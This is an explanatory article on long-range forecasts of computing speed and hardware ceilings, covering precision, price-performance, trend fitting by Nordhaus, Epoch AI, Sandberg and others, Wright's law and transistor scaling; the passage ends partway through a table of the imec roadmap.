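# Long-range forecasts of computing speed, and whether computing speed equals human-level output

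## What does a forecast of computing speed measure?

A forecast of computing speed projects how much arithmetic computers will do per second, per dollar or per unit of energy at some later date. Chip makers publish plans for the next few years. Long-range forecasts go decades further, a few of them to 2100, and forecasters mostly make them by fitting a curve to the performance of past machines and extending it. Much of the interest in these curves comes from artificial intelligence (AI). If thinking takes a definite amount of computation, a curve of computing speed seems to show when computers will reach that amount, and forecasters have often used such curves to name the year when a machine will do what a person does.

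"Computing speed" can refer to at least five quantities that grow at different rates, and the figure for any one of them can change by a factor of a thousand depending on which kind of arithmetic the forecaster counts. Most published forecasts that extend past 2050 project operations per dollar or per joule, but readers can easily mistake these for the speed of a chip.

### Units

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part, such as 0.27 × 3.1. Speed is the number of FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Chip makers usually write this as FLOPS, with a prefix. A teraFLOPS is 10¹² FLOP/s, a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ and an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸.

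A device is one processor package as a customer buys it. In AI data centres it is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many thousands of calculations at once. One device can hold several pieces of silicon, called dies. The chip designer AMD puts eight compute dies in its MI455X. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has two dies with 336 billion transistors in total. A maker can therefore speed up a device just by putting more silicon in it.

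Peak speed, the figure on the maker's data sheet, is the number of operations a device can do per clock tick multiplied by the number of ticks per second. A program reaches it only if every arithmetic unit is busy at every tick. Real programs fall short, often because data arrive from memory too slowly.

Precision is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that the machine uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 32-bit number about seven. A 4-bit number can take at most sixteen values. To make such coarse numbers usable, AMD lets each block of 16 or 32 of them share a scale factor. Physical simulations often need 64 bits because small rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps, but neural networks can work with much less precise arithmetic. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so a chip can process more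 of them per second. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the throughput.

### One device, many speeds

NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 33 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, which is about 1,060 times as fast. Both are valid measures of the chip's speed. The table compares Rubin with AMD's MI455X and NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 GPU that many analysts use as a reference point. All figures are peak speeds in trillions of FLOP/s.

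| Precision | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | MI455X (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 67 | 33 | 5 |
| 32 bits | 67 | 130 | 315 |
| 16 bits | 989 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 17,500 | 20,100 |
| 4 bits | none listed | 35,000 | 40,300 |

The rule of thumb holds well between 8 and 4 bits but poorly at higher precisions. Rubin is 31 times faster at 16 bits than at 32, because designers now give most of the silicon to units that multiply whole blocks of short numbers at once. AMD rates the MI455X as about 8,000 times faster at 4 bits than at 64.

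NVIDIA (2023) lists the H100's speed at 8 bits as 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, twice the number in the table. This larger figure, called a sparse rating, assumes that half the values in one of the two blocks being multiplied are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood lists both ratings, and the table uses the lower, dense one. NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin, 50,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, is also sparse.

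The table shows that computing speed can rise at one precision and fall at another. Rubin is almost nine times as fast as the H100 at 8 bits, but half as fast at 64 bits. AMD's 64-bit speed fell even more. The American supercomputer Lux has a little over 4,000 of AMD's previous GPU, the MI355X, and reaches 317 petaFLOPS at 64 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). That is nearly 80 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, compared with 5 trillion for the MI455X, even though AMD quadrupled the 8-bit speed. A forecaster who tracked AMD's main AI chip at 64 bits would have recorded a fifteenfold drop in 2026.

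By its specifications, the MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, is the fastest GPU of late 2026 for 8-bit and 4-bit work, about 15% faster than NVIDIA's Rubin. Epoch AI noted in late October that NVIDIA had only recently begun to ship Rubin. The ranking for 64-bit work is about to change completely. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* reports that AMD plans to ship a sister chip, the MI430X, in the first half of 2027, with a 64-bit speed of 288 trillion FLOP/s.

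Some of the past growth in computing speed came from using lower-precision numbers and cannot be repeated. AI developers went from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits in about a decade, and Epoch AI judges that there is little or no room to go lower. If a curve of FLOP/s per device uses lower-precision figures for later years, its slope includes this one-time gain.

### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the turn to parallel machines

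Moore's law was one of two regularities that drove earlier gains in computing speed. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. The law concerns the number of transistors and does not by itself imply that chips run faster.

The speed came from a second regularity, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and operating voltage both shrink by a factor of k, its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls by a factor of k, and it can switch k times as often. Its switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls by a factor of k × k² ÷ k = k². The transistor's area also falls by a factor of k², so power per square millimetre stays constant. With k at about 1.4, each generation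 gave designers twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat.

Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. Transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, and once the voltage stopped falling, a faster clock made the chip hotter. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz desktop processor in 2004, while the MI455X, 22 years later, has a peak clock of 2.4 gigahertz.

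Transistors kept getting smaller, though, and designers used the extra ones to add arithmetic units that work in parallel. Dividing the MI455X's 8-bit rating by its clock rate gives about 8.4 million operations per clock cycle. Until about 2005, a new chip sped up nearly any program. Since then, the large gains have been in work that can be split into many parts and done in parallel. Neural networks benefit because they consist mostly of multiplications that do not depend on one another. Work in which each step needs the result of the previous one has sped up much less. Curves that run from the 1970s to the present combine these two kinds of progress in one line.

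### Five quantities under one name

Forecasts of "computing speed" may refer to any of the following.

1. Speed per device, in FLOP/s. For Rubin this is 1.75 × 10¹⁶ at 8 bits.
2. Speed per dollar, or price-performance. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release, by Epoch AI's figures, which works out at 58 billion FLOP/s per dollar at 8 bits.
3. Operations per joule, which is the same thing as FLOP/s per watt. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, for about 7 trillion 8-bit FLOP per joule.
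4. Speed per supercomputer, meaning many devices at work on one problem. The Chinese machine LineShine leads the TOP500 ranking with 2.198 exaFLOPS at 64 bits.
5. The speed of the world's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put AI chips alone at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s at 8 bits.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's dense 8-bit rating by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, so one Rubin counts as nearly nine H100s. It calls the result an imperfect proxy because the calculation is based on specifications on paper.

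Speed per dollar, speed per device and the world's total stock of computing power grow at different rates. Between NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 and its H100 of 2022, computation per dollar rose seventeenfold on Epoch AI's count, but the price of the chip also rose sixfold. Speed per device therefore grew about a hundredfold, and confusing the two trends would have produced an error of a factor of six after six years. The world's stock grows faster still because buyers keep spending more. It tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while speed per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

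The TOP500 list of supercomputers shows how far a long-trusted series can drift from what people want it to track. Since 1993 it has ranked machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. This test has the merit of measuring sustained speed, which for LineShine is about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). But the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by just 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, to 19.57 exaFLOPS, and only 27 machines were new, the fewest in the list's history, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

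Hardware was still improving, and AI companies were buying it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and it puts the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision, that is about 150 times the combined speed of the TOP500 list, but most of the gap arises because the list measures speed at 64-bit precision. At 64 bits, 1.5 million actual H100s would have a peak speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about five times the list's total.

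Energy figures depend on which power use is counted. The figure of 7 trillion operations per joule for Rubin is based on its share of the site's power. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gave the GPU's own draw as roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which would make the figure nearly 10 trillion. At 64 bits, the same Rubin site would perform about 13 billion operations per joule, a quarter of what LineShine achieves with ordinary processors and no GPUs.

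### From operations per dollar to speed per device

Suppose a forecaster projects that a dollar of hardware will one day buy a thousand times the speed it bought with the H100, or 58 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits. To learn how fast a single device will be, the reader needs a price:

speed per device = speed per dollar × price of the device

The same forecast of price-performance gives different device speeds depending on the price assumed. A $34,000 device would reach 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If the price rises sixfold again, as it did between the P100 and the H100, the device would reach 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the price falls back to the P100's $5,700, it would reach 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The highest of these speeds is 36 times the lowest.

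The device must also run without melting, which gives a second equation:

speed per device = operations per joule × power in watts

At the efficiency of a Rubin site, a device with 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need about 280 kilowatts, the power used by 113 Rubin GPUs and their share of the site's overheads. Either efficiency rises more than a hundredfold by then or the "device" is a room full of cabinets, and a projection of operations per dollar does not show which.

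The third assumption is the precision of the operations counted. If the forecaster counted 16-bit operations and the reader takes them for 4-bit ones, the Rubin chip's speed ratings suggest the reader will be off by a factor of about nine.

Forecasts are also easy to confuse because they use different units. Some give speed per dollar, and others give the total number of operations that a dollar buys over the life of the hardware. An H100 performs 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, if it runs at its 8-bit peak for four years, which is about as long as leading chips stay in use for training the most advanced models. Its speed per dollar is also called "operations per dollar", but that figure is smaller by a factor of a hundred million, roughly the number of seconds in four years. Neither figure includes the cost of electricity or of the servers and buildings around the chip.

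### Speed and work

A forecast of computing speed is a claim about machines. If the quantity, precision and price are stated, someone can check the forecast against a data sheet when the forecast year arrives. How fast the machines will be is an engineering and economic question, and past trends and physics both help answer it.

A forecast of computing speed does not measure how much human work that speed can produce. Equating 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with one human worker assumes a conversion rate between operations and work, and assumes that software exists to achieve it. Hardware trends cannot establish either assumption. Even the conversion rate from arithmetic speed to the capacity to run today's AI systems is not fixed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew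 2.6-fold. The agent index also accounts for memory and the links between chips, but it still measures what the hardware can process and does not measure how well the agents did the tasks.

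## How are past trends extended to 2100?

A forecaster who wants to extend past progress starts with a list of machines, the date when each came out, and its speed or its speed per dollar. The next step is to plot the logarithm of that figure against the date, because growth by a constant percentage a year then forms a straight line. Regression finds the line that passes closest to the points:

log₁₀ P(t) = a + b × t

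P is speed or speed per dollar, t is the year, and b is the slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The doubling time T is 0.301 ÷ b, since 0.301 is the base-ten logarithm of 2. Extending the line by n years multiplies P by 2^(n/T).

Over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of about 2 × 10¹¹. With a doubling time of 2.5 years the factor is about 10⁹, and with three years it is about 3 × 10⁷. After one decade, the two-year trend is only about three times as high as the three-year trend, but by 2100 it is nearly 6,000 times as high. A forecast for 2100 therefore depends on differences in doubling time that are barely detectable in ten years of data.

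### The data behind the lines

The economist William Nordhaus built the longest series, which covers a century and a half of computing, starting with calculation by hand (*The Progress of Computing*, 2001). He converted each machine's performance into "standard operations", a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications, and calculated the cost of a million of them per second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that much of his data came from *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

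Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the Second World War, followed by growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Within that later period, his rates ranged from under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to around 80% a year after 1980, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. Nordhaus (2002), in a later draft of *The Progress of Computing*, put the average since 1900 at 30 to 35% a year. The forecast therefore depends largely on the starting year. At 30% a year, speed per dollar grows by a factor of about 4 × 10⁸ in 75 years, and at 80% it grows by a factor of 10¹⁹. The size of the past gain is also uncertain. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* puts it at a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard.

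H. Koh and C. L. Magee published another widely used collection in 2006, covering calculations per second, storage and bandwidth, along with the cost of each. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that the growth rate of these measures rises over a long enough span, so the points bend upwards on a logarithmic plot. Several curves fit about equally well, and some reach infinity at a finite date.

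GPUs are the more relevant machines for AI. Epoch AI merged two earlier datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted lines to their 32-bit speed per dollar. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across the whole list, every 2.95 years for the 57 GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in their month of release, and every 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning. Epoch AI distrusts the last figure as a measure of hardware progress because laboratories may have bought better GPUs as their budgets grew. With only 26 GPUs, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is also wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years. If exponential growth continued at a constant rate within that interval, speed per dollar would rise over 75 years by a factor of between 2 × 10⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁴. For the full list, the interval is 2.24 to 2.72 years, which on the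 same assumption gives a factor of between 2 × 10⁸ and 10¹⁰.

Epoch AI concluded from this work that a doubling time under two years or over three was implausible for the period. Its estimates have since changed. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, October 2024) gave a rate that implies doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI now reports growth of 49% a year, which means doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Over 75 years, the two rates would produce results that differ by a factor of nearly 30,000.

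The 1.7-year figure is calculated differently from the older one, so the two do not directly contradict each other. The GPU study counted every model once. The new series divides the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so it can rise because buyers switch to a better chip that was already on sale. It also measures computing power in "bit-operations", meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 gets practically the same score at 16 bits as at 8, so the series excludes much of the one-time gain from shorter numbers.

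The fit's weak point is that it covers only twelve quarters, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Growth in that period was uneven: about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling every year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A longer comparison gives some support to the 1.7-year figure. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. That is a doubling about every 1.8 years, though it is based on just two chips.

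By contrast, the fullest check from outside Epoch AI, *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. It took account of new chip types and cloud computing, but came out before the Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed per device grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found the same doubling time in 47 AI chips, plus a separate tenfold jump for chips that moved from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on "tensor" units, which multiply blocks of numbers. NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 has no tensor units and reaches 19 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The V100, a year newer, reaches 31 trillion on its ordinary 16-bit units and about 120 trillion on its tensor units. Comparing each chip's best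 16-bit speed gives a sixfold gain in about a year, but extending that rate to 2100 would treat a one-off change in design as if it recurred every year.

The table shows the factor by which each quantity would change if its past rate of change continued for 75 years. None of these authors predicted that their rate would last that long.

| Series | Quantity | Doubling time (years) | Growth in 75 years |
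|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, since 1900 | speed per dollar | 2.3–2.6 | 4 × 10⁸ to 6 × 10⁹ |
| Nordhaus, 1940–2001 | speed per dollar | 1.6 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nordhaus, 1980–2001 | speed per dollar | 1.2 | 10¹⁹ |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | speed per dollar, 32 bits | 2.46 | 1.5 × 10⁹ |
| Epoch AI, top GPUs | speed per dollar, 32 bits | 2.95 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | speed per dollar, 32 bits | 2.07 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
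| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | bit-operations per second per dollar | 1.7 | 10¹³ |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | speed per device, 16 bits | 2.3 | 10¹⁰ |

Part of the disagreement comes from changes in the type of chip used. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on hardware forecasting, argues that a trend like Moore's law describes progress within one era of chip design and does not carry over to the next. A trend fitted only to ordinary processors would have missed AI developers' move to GPUs. Fitting one trend to both types and extending it assumes that comparable switches will keep happening at regular intervals.

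### Curves that level off

Growth at a fixed percentage has to end somewhere, so some forecasters replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve. One common form is

log₁₀ P(t) = a + L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the total number of orders of magnitude the technology will ever gain, t₀ is the year of fastest growth and k sets how abruptly the curve bends. The hard part is choosing L.

Ajeya Cotra extended past trends to 2100 by judgement in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the total number of operations a dollar buys in her model doubles every 2.5 years at first and levels off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. An unbroken 2.5-year trend would give a thousand times more. A millionfold gain is six orders of magnitude, half as many as computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s.

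Cotra also checked whether known sources of progress could support the early part of the curve. She allowed a factor of about 3 for better transistors, 6 for chips designed around deep learning, and three separate factors of 2 for lower costs, for instance because makers can spread the cost of a design over more years once progress slows. Together these multiply to a 144-fold gain in about 20 years, or a doubling about every 2.8 years. Cotra gave no similar breakdown for the remaining 7,000-fold gain up to 2100, and she called the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model.

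### Sandberg's simulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) uses past data to set the ceiling in its forecast of computing speed per dollar, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per dollar. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, needed the forecast to estimate when a computer could simulate a human brain in detail. His Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, and its runs treat the hardware as follows.

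1. Take the N machines in Koh and Magee's data and draw N of them at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others drop out.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve to the drawn machines and extend it.
3. Draw a project budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a computing requirement that depends on how finely the simulation must copy the brain.
4. Find the year in which speed per dollar times the budget first meets the requirement.

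Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, which also included random dates for brain scanning and neuroscience. The median speed per dollar in 2100 was 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶, a spread of 37 orders of magnitude.

The interval is so wide because the data contain almost no information about the ceiling, L. Computing had not begun to level off, and many S-curves with very different values of L look alike until they do. Dropping a few machines from the sample and counting a few others twice moves the top of the curve a long way but hardly changes the fit to the past.

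In an appendix, Sandberg ran the model on Nordhaus's 2001 data instead. The median for 2100 fell to 6.4 × 10⁸ million standard operations per second per dollar, with a 90% interval from 77,000 to 4.9 × 10¹⁸. A standard operation is roughly equivalent to one instruction, so changing the dataset lowered the median by a factor of about a trillion, even though both datasets cover the history of the same industry.

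The upper end of the main interval, 3.0 × 10⁵² instructions per second per dollar, is also hard to reconcile with physical limits. A footnote in Sandberg's paper cites bounds of about 10³³ operations per second per joule of energy in the machine and about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of its mass. It also gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that uses single atoms as bits. These bounds are per joule and per kilogram, so a dollar figure cannot break them by itself. But even at 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, with one bit per instruction, a dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms of computer. With atoms as bits, it would have to buy 3 billion tonnes. The median is far below all three bounds, but it would still require a lot of power at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If each instruction erased one bit at room temperature, a dollar's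 worth of hardware at the median would draw about 2 megawatts. Sandberg's fitting procedure gives every curve an endpoint but does not check it against physical limits.

The simulated arrival dates changed much less than the figures for 2100. Half of the successful runs reached brain emulation before 2064 with Koh and Magee's data and before 2059 with Nordhaus's. Those medians exclude the runs in which hardware never became good enough, and the share of such runs rose from 20% to 51%.

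Another appendix replaces the S-curve with a plain exponential, which moves the median from 2064 to 2115, with half of the runs between 2101 and 2129. The dates are later even though an exponential has no ceiling, because a straight line on the logarithmic plot follows the average pace of the whole record, while an S-curve can steepen to match the faster growth after 2000 and continue at that pace for some decades before it flattens. Sandberg writes that other datasets and curves do not change his conclusions drastically, but 51 years is a large change in a forecast date. He also considered splitting the record and fitting a faster exponential to its latest part, but warned that choosing breakpoints freely would allow nearly any rate of progress.

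### Trends as random walks

Regression treats each departure from the line as temporary. If chips are unusually expensive one year, the model expects prices to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model in which departures last:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift, negative if the cost falls) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The model is a random walk with drift, so a shock that raises the cost by 20% also raises the expected cost in every later year by 20%. Later shocks can add to this increase or offset it.

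To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which adds up over every year of the forecast. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well, and it approaches 1 as the record lengthens. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, τ²/m is the larger term, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. This applies to a forecast that extends 15 years of GPU data by 75 years, for which τ²/m is about five times τ.

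Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting: they stood at a past date, used only the data available then, and compared the forecast with what happened. They did this for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon in the predicted way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tends to be followed by a shock in the same direction. To allow for this, they let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year's change. The variance of the forecast becomes K² × A* ÷ (1 + θ²), with

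A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

and θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors well.

In their transistor data, which cover 38 years, the logarithm of the cost per transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year, a 39% annual drop, and K was 0.24. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the formula gives a 95% range that extends a factor of about 37 above and below the central value. For a forecast to 2100, 75 years ahead, that factor is about 20,000. The central forecast is then that the cost falls by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁶, with a range from 10¹² to 4 × 10²⁰.

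That range covers fewer than nine orders of magnitude, compared with Sandberg's 37, mainly because the random walk assumes that the underlying rate never changes. The forecaster may be unsure what the rate is, but the model sets no upper limit on progress. The hindcasts do include technologies whose trends broke, so the measured error already reflects breaks of the usual size. Farmer and Lafond report that their results barely change if they include forecasts up to 73 years ahead, but only one of their series, the cost of American milk, is long enough to test forecasts beyond 34 years. They also found that progress at longer horizons tended to be slightly slower than predicted. In a footnote, they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

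### Wright's law

All these methods make progress a function of the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, proposed that cost depends on how much an industry has made:

cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production and B and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage. A common explanation is learning by doing, with total output as a rough measure of the effort that has gone into the technology.

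Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with the generalised Moore's law (cost falls exponentially with time) and four other formulas. They hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, each with between 10 and 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was only slightly less accurate, mostly at long horizons. A formula from Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. This is also a reason for caution about S-curves, because an extra parameter can improve the fit to past data but make the forecast worse.

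The two laws perform alike because, as the economist Devendra Sahal had pointed out, they are equivalent when production grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), where m and g are now yearly rates. Then t = ln(x) ÷ g, so cost is proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of w were close to m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law overpredicts, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

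Past data therefore cannot settle which law is right, but the choice matters greatly for 2100 because production cannot keep multiplying at its present rate. Epoch AI's growth rates, 2.5-fold a year for the computing power sold and 1.49-fold for speed per dollar, imply that spending is growing by about 68% a year. Buyers spent nearly $200 billion on these chips in 2025. At that growth rate, spending would exceed the present output of the world economy in about twelve years.

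A rough calculation shows how much the two laws' forecasts for 2100 could differ. The growth rates of 2.5 and 1.49 give w = 0.44, so each doubling of cumulative output raises speed per dollar by about 35%. Because the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, that year's sales made up two thirds of it. If sales then stayed at the 2025 level until 2100, cumulative output would grow about 51-fold, and speed per dollar would rise five- or sixfold under Wright's law, compared with 10¹³-fold under the time trend. Three years of data are far too few to estimate w with any confidence, and sales are unlikely to stop growing immediately. But a forecaster who extends the time trend to 2100 is assuming that something will keep driving progress when spending can no longer grow at this pace.

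## Where do physics and chip engineering set a ceiling?

A curve fitted to past machines gives almost no indication of where growth will stop, so some forecasters start from the parts of a chip instead. They estimate how small a transistor can get, how many transistors a processor needs or how much energy an operation must use, and from that they calculate a maximum speed. This ceiling applies only to chips made of those parts.

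### A ceiling from transistor size

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a model from 2022, explains the speed of a GPU by the size of its transistors and its number of cores, the small processors that work in parallel. Epoch AI fitted it to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The quantity is peak speed per device in 32-bit arithmetic, without tensor units. The fitted equation is

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

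Process size is the chipmaker's label for a generation of manufacturing, given in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89%, and halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by 32%. Core count and process size together account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed.

1. Extend the past trends in process size and core count for leading GPUs.
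2. Draw a minimum transistor size at random. Most draws lie between 0.7 and 3 nm. The lower figure is the width of the thinnest part of a prototype transistor from 2020, not much more than a silicon atom.
3. Draw a minimum number of transistors per core. The lowest in the data is 600,000, and the lowest among GPUs used for machine learning is about 2.4 million.
4. Calculate speed year by year, and hold each feature constant once it reaches its limit.

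Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, growth in computing speed slows when transistors stop shrinking, in about 2030 (the median date). After that, designers can add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors. That option runs out in about 2033, and speed stops growing. The plateau starts between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In the model, a chip with 0.7 nm transistors needs roughly 16,000 cores to reach the lower speed and 200,000 to reach the higher one.

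Epoch AI also converts the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming three years of use. That figure appears to be a mistake, because it is the total number of operations the chip would perform in three years. If the chip cost $34,000, the price of an H100, it would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

The model leaves out 3D stacking, packages with several dies, lower precision, and optical or other new technology, all of which could make a device faster. Epoch AI lists most of these gaps itself, and argues that bigger chips would raise speed per device but not speed per dollar. Accounting for other missing factors would make the ceiling lower or harder to reach. The model includes heat only indirectly, and it assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past pace until they reach the limit.

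Process size is the weakest part of the model. It no longer measures any part of a chip, though Epoch AI found that it once closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that nothing on a "2 nm" chip measures 2 nm, and the gates of neighbouring transistors are 48 nm apart. Chip makers can therefore move on to "0.5 nm" and "0.3 nm" generations without building anything smaller than an atom.

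For real dimensions, however, 0.7 nm is a generous limit. Until recently, leading transistors carried current through a channel made of a thin upright fin of silicon. In an article by Lammers, Victor Moroz of the chip-software company Synopsys explains that the width of manufactured fins varies by about 0.6 nm (one standard deviation). Fins under about 3.5 nm risk collapse, so makers have to aim for at least about 5.5 nm to allow for this variation. Newer transistors use flat sheets grown layer by layer, which vary by less than 0.2 nm. This permits thinner channels, but a single laboratory device is still weak evidence of what a factory can make by the billion.

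### The chips of 2026 against the model

In 32-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's Rubin has a peak speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and AMD's MI455X has a peak speed of 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Both are within the predicted range a year before the earliest date for the plateau, so neither has exceeded the ceiling. AMD's figure is strictly comparable only if it excludes AMD's own matrix units. Rubin's 8-bit rating is 17 times the top of the range, but the model doesn't cover 8-bit arithmetic.

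The pace of improvement also fits the earlier trend so far. Epoch AI found that the 32-bit speed of leading GPUs doubled every 2.7 years. Starting from the H100's 67 trillion FLOP/s in 2022, that rate gives about 190 trillion in 2026, which falls between the speeds of the new AMD and NVIDIA chips. If the rate continues, AMD will pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in about 2031 and NVIDIA in about 2034.

The agreement is less impressive when the comparison is per die. Rubin's two dies reach 65 trillion FLOP/s each, slightly less than the H100's single die, even though each has about twice as many transistors. NVIDIA's 32-bit speed per die has therefore not grown in four years. NVIDIA put the extra transistors into tensor units, and 8-bit speed per die more than quadrupled over the same period, so physics did not cause the stall. 32-bit speed could therefore plateau when forecast for reasons unrelated to the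 size of atoms, while the arithmetic that AI uses continues to speed up.

### When shrinking ends

The chip industry publishes its own component forecasts, and the most influential now comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing methods with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others. For each generation, it forecasts the gate pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and the cell height, which is the height of the standard blocks designers use to build logic. Multiplying the two gives a common proxy for the area that a piece of logic needs. The dates and dimensions below are from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last column is calculated from them.

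| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | in production | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 ("1.4 nm") | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 ("1 nm") | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
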